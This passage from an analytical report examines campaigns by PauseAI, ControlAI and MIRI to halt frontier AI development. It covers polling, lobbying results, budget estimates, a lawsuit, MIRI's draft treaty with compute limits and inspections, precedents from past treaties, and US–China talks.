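Later polls fit this pattern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right speed and 8 per cent too slowly. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) is more encouraging for the halt groups, because the bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Many of the 68 per cent might still prefer strict standards if a pollster offered that option.

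Small changes in wording also affect poll results. In 2023 YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question that gave more weight to technology leaders who opposed a pause, and estimated support at 51 per cent.

None of these figures shows how many people would change their vote over AI. In 2023, when polls found support for a pause, 72 per cent of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, according to a survey quoted in *Effective AI Outreach*. People have become more concerned since, and 74 per cent in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue. But they may be concerned about things other than extinction. About eight in ten adults in the October poll thought it very important for the government to keep AI under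 human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

Voters are also less keen on working with other countries, which the halt groups need. In an AI Policy Institute survey, only 55 per cent supported coordinating with allies on standards, and 26 per cent opposed it. The question did not even mention an agreement with China.

### Extinction is a weak recruiting message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI make people want to act. Among 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that existential risk came last because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential growth hard to imagine and see no connection between the extinction story and their own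 lives.

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, reported a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. On the trial's index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as opinion. The group's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* was a request for about $53,000 to run similar experiments in Britain and the United States.

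*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, which opposes the halt groups, cites a large British study as evidence that the extinction message has largely failed, and predicts a flood of messages about warfare and the environment instead. This overstates the study's finding, because a message can be the weakest of several and still move some people, and a movement starts with a committed minority rather than the average adult. In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

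PauseAI has responded by campaigning about jobs to introduce people to the subject. ControlAI refuses to do this, and counts a politician's speech as a success only if the speech mentions extinction or superintelligence, because it thinks vague dislike of AI leads to weak laws. The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement at all. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he fears that such a movement would drop extinction, and that a badly run one could damage the field's two main assets, its expert credibility and the public's mild support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will inevitably deal with AI, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the law.

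McCoy is probably right that AI would become a political issue even if advocacy groups stayed out of politics. But Leicht's worry is serious, because a politician can satisfy voters who fear for their jobs by protecting those jobs, without restricting superintelligence. PauseAI would then have built public support for job protection instead of a halt.

### What ControlAI achieved with British lawmakers

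Lawmakers have been more receptive to talk of extinction than these experiments suggest. ControlAI had no contacts in the British parliament when it began writing to politicians in December 2024, and only about three of its staff briefed them. By February 2026, 112 lawmakers had signed its campaign statement, and by 5 May 125 had. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign.

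The May figures come from a comparison of British campaigns. One of its co-authors, lgonza, is a member of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the comparison. The comparison is therefore not independent, as its authors acknowledge.

The 48.5 per cent success rate covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. They were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the email, so ControlAI can't assume it would win over half of the rest. It had held about 160 meetings by May. If each was with one politician, that rate would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures. The others presumably signed by email or agreed before the meeting began.

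The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position and does not ask for a ban or a treaty. Signatories affirm that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. They ask Britain to deliver the binding regulation of powerful AI that it has already promised. People signed the statement even though MPs and their staff had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

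A critic on the forum LessWrong thought the signatures proved little. The critic counted 35 MPs among the 112, about 5 per cent of the 650 in the House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords, which has less power, or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the MPs at random and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. In the same month, 33 MPs had signed an unrelated motion about AI, so collecting a few dozen names may not be very hard. But the head of CeSIA, a French group that does similar work, was impressed by the total.

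Lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for how quickly it recruited lawmakers. That ranking depends on counting every kind of lawmaker. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, and about half of those, or roughly 46, were MPs. The table shows how many MPs some of the campaigns gained each month, calculated from the comparison's figures.

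| Campaign | What MPs backed | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| ControlAI | Its statement on superintelligence | 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Letters against climate policies | 50 | 36 | 1.4 |

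ControlAI therefore gained support among MPs at an ordinary pace, or a slightly slower one if measured from September 2024, when one of its advisers says the briefings began. But it did well for three people with an unfamiliar subject, since most of the other campaigns had large advantages. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and polls already showed that 61 per cent of the public wanted a referendum. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

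The Big Ask is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI has got as far as two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026 and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with the group's help, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require the minister to report on possible causes, including the development of superintelligence. This is closer to the "off switch" that MIRI would accept than to a ban. The MPs tabled the amendment on 18 March, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

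PauseAI UK may have had a small success with a lab. Da Rui and Fournes point out that a couple of months after the group's letter to Google DeepMind, Google let the UK AI Security Institute test Gemini 3 Pro before release, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google might have done so anyway, and the change did not delay the model.

### Results in other countries

ControlAI has started using its British method in other countries. By March 2026 it had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers, according to a report by its chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026). In Canada, one staff member with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. Parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed, and Miotti, Tegmark, Aguirre and MIRI's Malo Bourgon gave evidence. The Canadian results support ControlAI's claim that ordinary recruits can repeat its results, at least in countries where fewer lobbyists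 compete for attention.

The United States matters far more than Britain because most frontier labs are there. With little more than one member of staff, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices. Supporters in Britain and the US used its website to send their lawmakers more than 160,000 messages. ControlAI has not reported a rate of public support from members of Congress, as it has for British lawmakers, so its American figures are better evidence that it reached lawmakers than that it persuaded them.

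The bill by Sanders and Casar is the closest thing to a legislative breakthrough. Soares and Yudkowsky met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, seven months before the poll on the bill. But Sanders had long campaigned against the power of billionaires and might have taken up AI without meeting them. Trump opposes slowing AI development, so the bill probably cannot become law while he is president, whatever voters think of it.

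### Whether politicians lack information or a reason to act

ControlAI thinks politicians are easy to persuade and mainly lack awareness, since most of those it meets have not heard of the statement that the lab heads signed in 2023. PauseAI thinks politicians can be fully persuaded and still do nothing unless voters pressure them.

ControlAI's own records partly support PauseAI's argument. When ControlAI had about 120 British signatories, it had counted 21 public declarations about extinction or superintelligence by politicians it had briefed. Even if a different signatory made each one, only about one in six had spoken publicly, which is close to the critic's figure of one MP in five. Information was enough to get many politicians to sign, but few of them took up the issue themselves.

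A reader of Alfour's essay on the Direct Institutional Plan suggested another reason for this gap. Passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money is much harder than signing a vague statement, and a politician would have to believe the underlying argument much more firmly to do it. If so, ControlAI has moved past persuasion too quickly, and PauseAI's voters would not fully make up for that.

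Messages from constituents win few signatures directly. ControlAI's British supporters sent over 10,000 emails, which won an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. A briefing wins one about half the time. Da Rui and Fournes expect briefers to make the argument and letters to show politicians how many voters care enough to write. They borrow this idea from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who argued that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A count of signatures misses most of that effect. A vote on a costly bill would test it better, but no legislature has held one yet.

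PauseAI and ControlAI disagree less in practice. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and ControlAI wants to recruit two million supporters who will write to and call lawmakers. Friends of the Earth needed both lobbyists and letter-writers, which suggests that a campaign for a halt will need both too, since its opponents are much richer.

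### The estimate of a 10 per cent chance for $50 million

ControlAI estimates that a budget of about $50 million a year would give it a 10 per cent chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence within a few years, and that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30 per cent. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, six to work on state legislatures, and teams in the other G7 countries. About $16 million of it would go on advertising, enough for very roughly two billion views in the US.

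ControlAI says these probabilities are mostly gut feeling, but it lists the obstacles it considered. It would have to:

- keep a good internal culture while growing extremely fast
- get at least as much from its spending as its cautious estimates assume
- prove its methods at this scale and keep raising the money
- make the issue one of the ten most important to people in the US and two or three other major countries
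- keep governments focused on extinction, so that they do not settle for a weaker policy
- see major powers join a ban, or a coalition form that is strong enough to deter those that stay out

For all six to have a 10 per cent chance of happening, they would need an average chance of about 68 per cent each, given that the earlier ones had happened (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). That seems reasonable for the internal culture, but it looks much too high for getting China and the US to agree, or for making superintelligence a top-ten issue in several countries, since extinction is the AI message that mobilises people least. One reader asked ControlAI for a forecasting record that would justify trusting its numbers.

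Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could still find the campaign worthwhile at a much lower figure. Even for a 1 per cent chance of preventing that, $50 million a year would be a small price. But donors can also fund other attempts, including work inside the labs, and they can't tell from an estimate for one plan whether the others are better.

### Whether industry money will outweigh public concern

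ControlAI expects to need less money than other campaigns. It argues that almost nobody wants to die, so it will not face an equally strong opposing campaign. By contrast, campaigners spent about $400 million on abortion in the US in 2024, and each side's spending largely offset the other's.

Halt advocates already face a well-funded industry lobby. Leading the Future, a political fundraising network backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising over $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer. In Britain, government records list at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with the advocacy group ControlAI. Google and DeepMind had 37 of these ministerial meetings at the department responsible for AI, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. Lgonza warns that the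 comparison with ControlAI is not like-for-like, because the group mainly approaches ordinary MPs and peers. The gap still matters because ministers would negotiate any treaty.

ControlAI's argument works only on people who accept that superintelligence would probably kill them. Investors who think it wouldn't kill them have a strong reason to fight a ban, because they have a lot to lose from one.

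The better-funded side does not always win, though. In a study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy, while those of organised interest groups had a considerable one. This finding is discouraging for anyone relying on polls, but it supports organising. For example, local campaigns against data centres, which house the computers that AI needs, held up more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. However, those residents had a nearby site to object to and a local council they could vote out, whereas voters have no similar influence over an AI training run in another country. Companies can also move a data centre to another town.

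### Whether warning governments could speed up the race

Critics also fear the campaign could make the danger worse. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* spread the fear of extinction from AI and partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. A commenter on ControlAI's funding plan argued that officials who were told AI could become a superweapon would likewise try to get it first. The commenter objected to ControlAI's briefings but supported public pressure, and wanted a movement of ordinary people strong enough to overrule the elite.

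ControlAI replied that Altman was an entrepreneur and Amodei an AI researcher, so both responded to the danger by doing more of what they already did. It argued that democratic governments should be more cautious because they spread decisions among many people. It added that informed leaders should not want a superintelligence that nobody can control, because it would give nobody power. The commenter answered that politicians also do what they already do, which is seek power. Another reader said politics had worked reasonably well for limiting nuclear weapons, and a third pointed out that politics had also been very effective in creating them.

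A briefing that warns about superintelligence can make a state see both more harm in losing control and more advantage in winning, which have opposite effects in the model by Roussel and colleagues. In 2014 few governments thought about either, so a warning could easily have drawn them into a race. By September 2026 the US Treasury secretary was saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. A government that has already heard about the advantage has more to learn about losing control. The objection that warnings backfire is therefore weaker for the US and China today, but it still applies to countries that have not yet joined the race.

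### Marches and the risk of violence

PauseAI UK's march in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people, and PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest so far. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with present harms from AI, and the two groups brought roughly equal numbers. A month later, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched in San Francisco, where Soares spoke, to ask lab heads to promise a pause if everyone else paused too.

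PauseAI UK said in the spring that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 300 marchers in February would have grown to about 730 by November, which fits reports that hundreds, or around 1,000, joined its march that month. The organisation imagines a march of a million people forcing the prime minister to open negotiations. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years at the same rate. PauseAI thinks superintelligence may come sooner than that, so its plan depends on a disaster or another shock to speed up recruitment.

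A larger movement is also harder to control. The 20-year-old arrested for the Molotov attack on Altman's home in April 2026 had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation. Da Rui and Fournes list an association with violence among the main ways their movement could fail, and say it would be catastrophic if the organisation did not act fast. PauseAI requires members to sign a code of conduct and can withdraw a chapter's right to use its name, but neither measure can stop a stranger from joining its public chat.

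One man's posts are weak evidence that campaigning causes violence. The police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house that weekend, and they reportedly had no connection with the man who wrote the posts. Transformer argues that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect, and that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. But the groups tell people that a few companies may soon kill everyone, and some listeners will take that as a reason for violence. Private talks with lab executives largely avoid this problem.

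### The lawsuit against frontier developers

Some campaigners have turned to the courts, where they don't need the support of most voters or a lab's consent. Non-profits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want a judge to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They quote the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger.

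If the judge agreed, five competitors would have to stop together, which no inside strategy has come close to achieving. The odds are probably poor because this would be a very unusual use of a consumer protection law, and the companies would certainly appeal. Even if the ruling stood, developers in China could continue.

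## What treaty proposals require and what past treaties achieved

Two years after MIRI turned to policy, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues studied what it would take to stop frontier AI development everywhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. Halt groups therefore seek a treaty that covers every country able to build frontier AI.

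Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to halt AI development, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They call its numbers guesses and admit that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. The draft is still the best guide to what a halt would involve, because most calls for a halt leave out the details.

### What MIRI's draft would ban and who would check

The draft measures AI training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

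| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written permission from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

Companies had already passed the upper limit of 10²⁴ training operations when MIRI proposed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

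Within 120 days, countries would also have to house any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a data centre that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Running at a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

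A new technical body would coordinate the inspectors, cameras and power measurements at these sites. If the body could not verify what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC, for example, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips.

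Limits on computing power would fail if researchers learned to train equally capable models with less of it. Governments would therefore also ban research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. To enforce the ban, they would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think enforcement may be manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

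An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the US and China as its first members, and could act only unanimously. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have an international agency run the system instead.

Any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously, so the US or China could veto a search of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for these inspections, prevents such vetoes by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. MIRI's draft relies more on each country's own spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers,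 who could claim asylum abroad.

A government with credible evidence that another country was trying to build superintelligence would normally start with measures such as sanctions. It could then sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and stop once the danger had passed, and could not use the attack to annex territory or change a regime. Countries that never signed the treaty would face the same threat.

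MIRI hopes few countries would want to stay out. Members could buy AI chips and use the coalition's computers for permitted work. Outsiders could buy neither chips nor the machines that make them, and members might refuse to import their AI services. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

These measures would work much better against a small country than against the US or China, whose nuclear weapons make it unsafe for anyone to bomb their data centres. The agreement would therefore last only as long as both of them wanted it, whatever the text said about leaving. Even a small country can hold out. North Korea, an example MIRI itself uses, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions.

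### How the other groups' proposals compare

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would pass their own laws first and then build international institutions to stop rivalry from undoing those laws. PauseAI (2024) wants a summit of world leaders to agree on a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign.

| | MIRI | ControlAI | PauseAI |
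|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | AIs that improve other AIs, can escape their environment or lack predictable limits | General AI more powerful than GPT-4, unless its safety can be guaranteed |
| Computing limit | 10²⁴ operations | Licences above set sizes | 10²⁵ operations, or a trillion parameters (weights) |
| Chips | In monitored data centres | In data centres that can shut systems down | Tracked, but with no rule on location |
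| Who inspects | The US and China, with a joint technical body | National regulators, later an international system | An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Violators | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Lost licences, prosecution or closure for companies | Liability for developers; no penalty for states |
| Non-signatories | No chips, and the same threat of force | Left to the later international institutions | Not covered, because every country is meant to sign |

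Under PauseAI's plan to have every country sign, one reluctant government could delay all the others, though the plan sounds fairer than MIRI's. MIRI's coalition could start with the US, China and the few countries that make advanced chips. PauseAI also suggests that its proposed agency might review training runs for models with as few as a billion parameters. People can run models of that size on a laptop, so the agency would spend much of its time reviewing harmless projects.

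ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, would ban AIs that improve other AIs. The ban covers only systems "found" through mathematical optimisation, which ControlAI says leaves most software alone. But one reader pointed out that nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, come from that kind of optimisation. The plan also relies on regulators who are independent of politicians, which China's one-party system is unlikely to produce. Foreign inspectors would be a more realistic check there, since China already lets the IAEA inspect some of its civil nuclear sites.

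ControlAI wanted a treaty before it began its campaign to brief lawmakers, so it did not adopt that goal merely to suit a lobbying method that was already working. Miotti co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which contains a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

In *Keep the Future Human*, FLI's Aguirre gives an example limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, recommends a conditional treaty that would let developers exceed a computing threshold under oversight. A government that wanted to look responsible without stopping its own companies would probably prefer a conditional treaty.

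### Secret projects, cheaper training and concentrated power

The obvious objection to a treaty is that someone would cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is enough to break the agreement, and 32 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷. A small secret project could therefore cheat fairly easily, but it would struggle to get far beyond existing models unless it found more efficient training methods.

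More efficient training is the harder problem. Historically, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in four years 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years, and in a little over six years a model trained at MIRI's limit would be as capable as one trained at Aguirre's limit today. Some gains also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

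The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. A few people with ordinary computers might develop a completely different approach to AI, and satellites would not detect them. PauseAI expects that training a superintelligence will eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less. It would consider banning the publication of some algorithms and limiting improvements in computer hardware, including ordinary consumer devices. MIRI's halt could last for decades, so research controls would have to work for far longer than anyone has tested them.

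AI progress since 2025 has weakened part of MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence much. Since then, AI has begun to speed up its own development, as METR found at Anthropic, so an agreement signed now would have to control what companies do with models they already have. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would require more invasive checks, and that delay might make verification impossible.

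Others worry about giving governments the power to centralise chips and track researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse this power, but reply that a race is more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history, if the winner could control its superintelligence at all. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is still far off, people would be accepting surveillance to prevent something that was not imminent.

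MIRI's draft would also let the US and China amend the treaty by themselves, while all other countries could only make recommendations. ControlAI and PauseAI might find that hard to defend, given their emphasis on democracy.

### Whether earlier treaties are good precedents

Scher and colleagues cite earlier treaties to show that governments can agree to measures like the ones they propose, but warn that these precedents do not prove the measures would work for AI. The table covers four precedents that halt advocates use, along with the landmine treaty, which campaigners achieved without the main military powers.

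| What countries restricted | Who pushed for it | Substitutes | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting gases (1987) | Scientists and diplomats, after consumer boycotts in the 1970s | Other chemicals | Countries report their own figures, and scientists measure the gases in the air |
| Blinding laser weapons (1995) | The Red Cross, Sweden and human rights groups | Lasers for aiming and measuring distance stayed legal | No inspections |
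| Human cloning (from 1997) | Scientists, ethicists and religious groups | Hardly needed, as few people wanted it | National laws only |
| The spread of nuclear weapons (1968) | Mainly the US and Soviet governments | Nuclear power, and protection by allies | IAEA inspections |
| Anti-personnel landmines (1997) | A public campaign and sympathetic governments | Other weapons | Countries report their own figures, and campaigners monitor them |

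Only the campaign against landmines was clearly led by a mass movement. Six organisations started it in 1992, and by 1997 it had won a treaty and a Nobel Peace Prize. More than 160 countries joined the treaty. They destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. But the US, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack. A similar campaign won a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed country has signed it.

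The landmine treaty is a discouraging precedent for PauseAI. It saved lives in the countries that joined, even without the great powers. But an AI treaty without the US and China would leave out most of the companies it was supposed to stop, so a movement could persuade more than a hundred governments to sign and still fail to halt AI development.

Industry mattered more with ozone. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, resisted regulation for years. It backed international limits in 1986, when it expected regulation and saw a market for replacements. AI companies have a partial substitute in tools for particular jobs, such as drug discovery, which all the halt groups would allow. But investors have funded general AI, and many would see these tools as a poor replacement.

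The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. In an online forum comment, Schwab contrasts this with the Paris climate agreement, which countries can leave without penalty. MIRI's plan to deny chips to non-members would work like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, but only while members control the chip supply.

Cheating on the ozone treaty was also easier to detect. In 2018 scientists found that a banned gas was entering the atmosphere faster than it should have been, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, although a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat.

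Restrictions on human cloning and blinding lasers are weaker precedents because few people stood to gain from either technology. Cloning is covered only by a United Nations declaration, national laws and some regional rules, not by a binding global treaty. One determined person can break rules like these. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although most scientists thought such an experiment was unacceptable. The protocol on blinding lasers forbids countries to use or transfer the weapons, but as Scher and colleagues note, it is not meant to stop everyone from testing or accidentally making one.

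The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the most impressive system of checks. The IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear sites with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Four failures in more than half a century is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, one failure of an AI treaty would kill everyone.

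The US and the Soviet Union also kept their own weapons under that treaty, whereas MIRI wants the US and China to give up something they are both racing to build. The missile treaties that the US and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 and 1991 are closer to what MIRI proposes. Each side let the other inspect its sites and destroyed weapons it already had, and the 1991 treaty required each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Large protests preceded the 1987 treaty, though how much they influenced it is disputed. The US withdrew from the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

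### How often treaties achieve their aims

Well-known treaties may make treaties in general seem more effective than they are, because people remember the successes. In 2022 the legal scholar Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman told Nautilus that they had searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 of those gave enough detail about their results for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

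*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance, which consistently worked. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed likely to make treaties more effective in other areas, such as security, human rights and the environment. The treaties that did work seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes.

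The result supports the halt groups' demand for binding rules with penalties rather than more promises. It also suggests that public campaigns could help a treaty work by changing what governments think is acceptable. But it does not show how likely an AI treaty is to succeed. The 53 treaties are a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 that exist, and researchers could include only those already covered by quantitative studies. Treaties with enforcement may also have worked better because their members already cared more about the subject.

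If a member of a trade treaty cheats, the others can withdraw the benefits of belonging. MIRI is trying to copy this advantage, and for most countries access to chips could be that benefit. It would be a weak incentive for the US, whose companies design most chips, and it will become a weaker one for China as it learns to make its own.

### How far the US and China are from a ban

The US and China have started to talk about AI, but not about stopping it. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that a discussion of guardrails earlier that year ended with nothing signed. Trump and Xi then met in Washington in September. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi was urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

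After three days, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." This could mislead people who follow the halt debate, because an agreement on "super intelligence" may now concern the ordinary AI that armies already use.

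Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported much the same disagreement as in September. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, adding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

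These guardrails restrict how armies use AI and help governments communicate when something goes wrong. Neither would stop a company from training a more powerful model, so each country could keep both promises and still develop AI as fast as before. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

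The talks do resemble the early, easiest steps of a possible longer route that Scher and colleagues sketch. The US and Chinese leaders first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. Their governments then open secure channels and exchange confidential information about their most important systems each year, and only much later accept limits on training. The two countries have another chance to go further in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

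The dispute between the US and China over chips could make a treaty harder to enforce. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain, with factories in a country that might want to cheat.

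### Whether a group with full lab access would still need a treaty

A halt group with full access to Anthropic's files and control of its board still could not inspect OpenAI's chips or stop DeepSeek from hiring researchers who left Anthropic. By MIRI's estimate, controlling every American lab would gain the group only about six months. It would still need a treaty unless one of those labs could make superintelligence safe in that time.

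However, access to the labs would make a treaty easier to design. Inspectors have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one, and the labs' engineers know more about this than most governments do. A lab could also let inspectors test their equipment on its own chips. The 1,200 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the US to support work on tools for such inspections.

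The halt groups may therefore be missing an opportunity by working so little with the labs. DuPont's support made it easier to persuade governments to accept an ozone treaty, and a frontier lab that openly backed a ban could do the same for an AI treaty. But DuPont resisted limits until regulation looked likely. If AI companies behave the same way, the groups will have to convince governments before they can expect much help from the labs.
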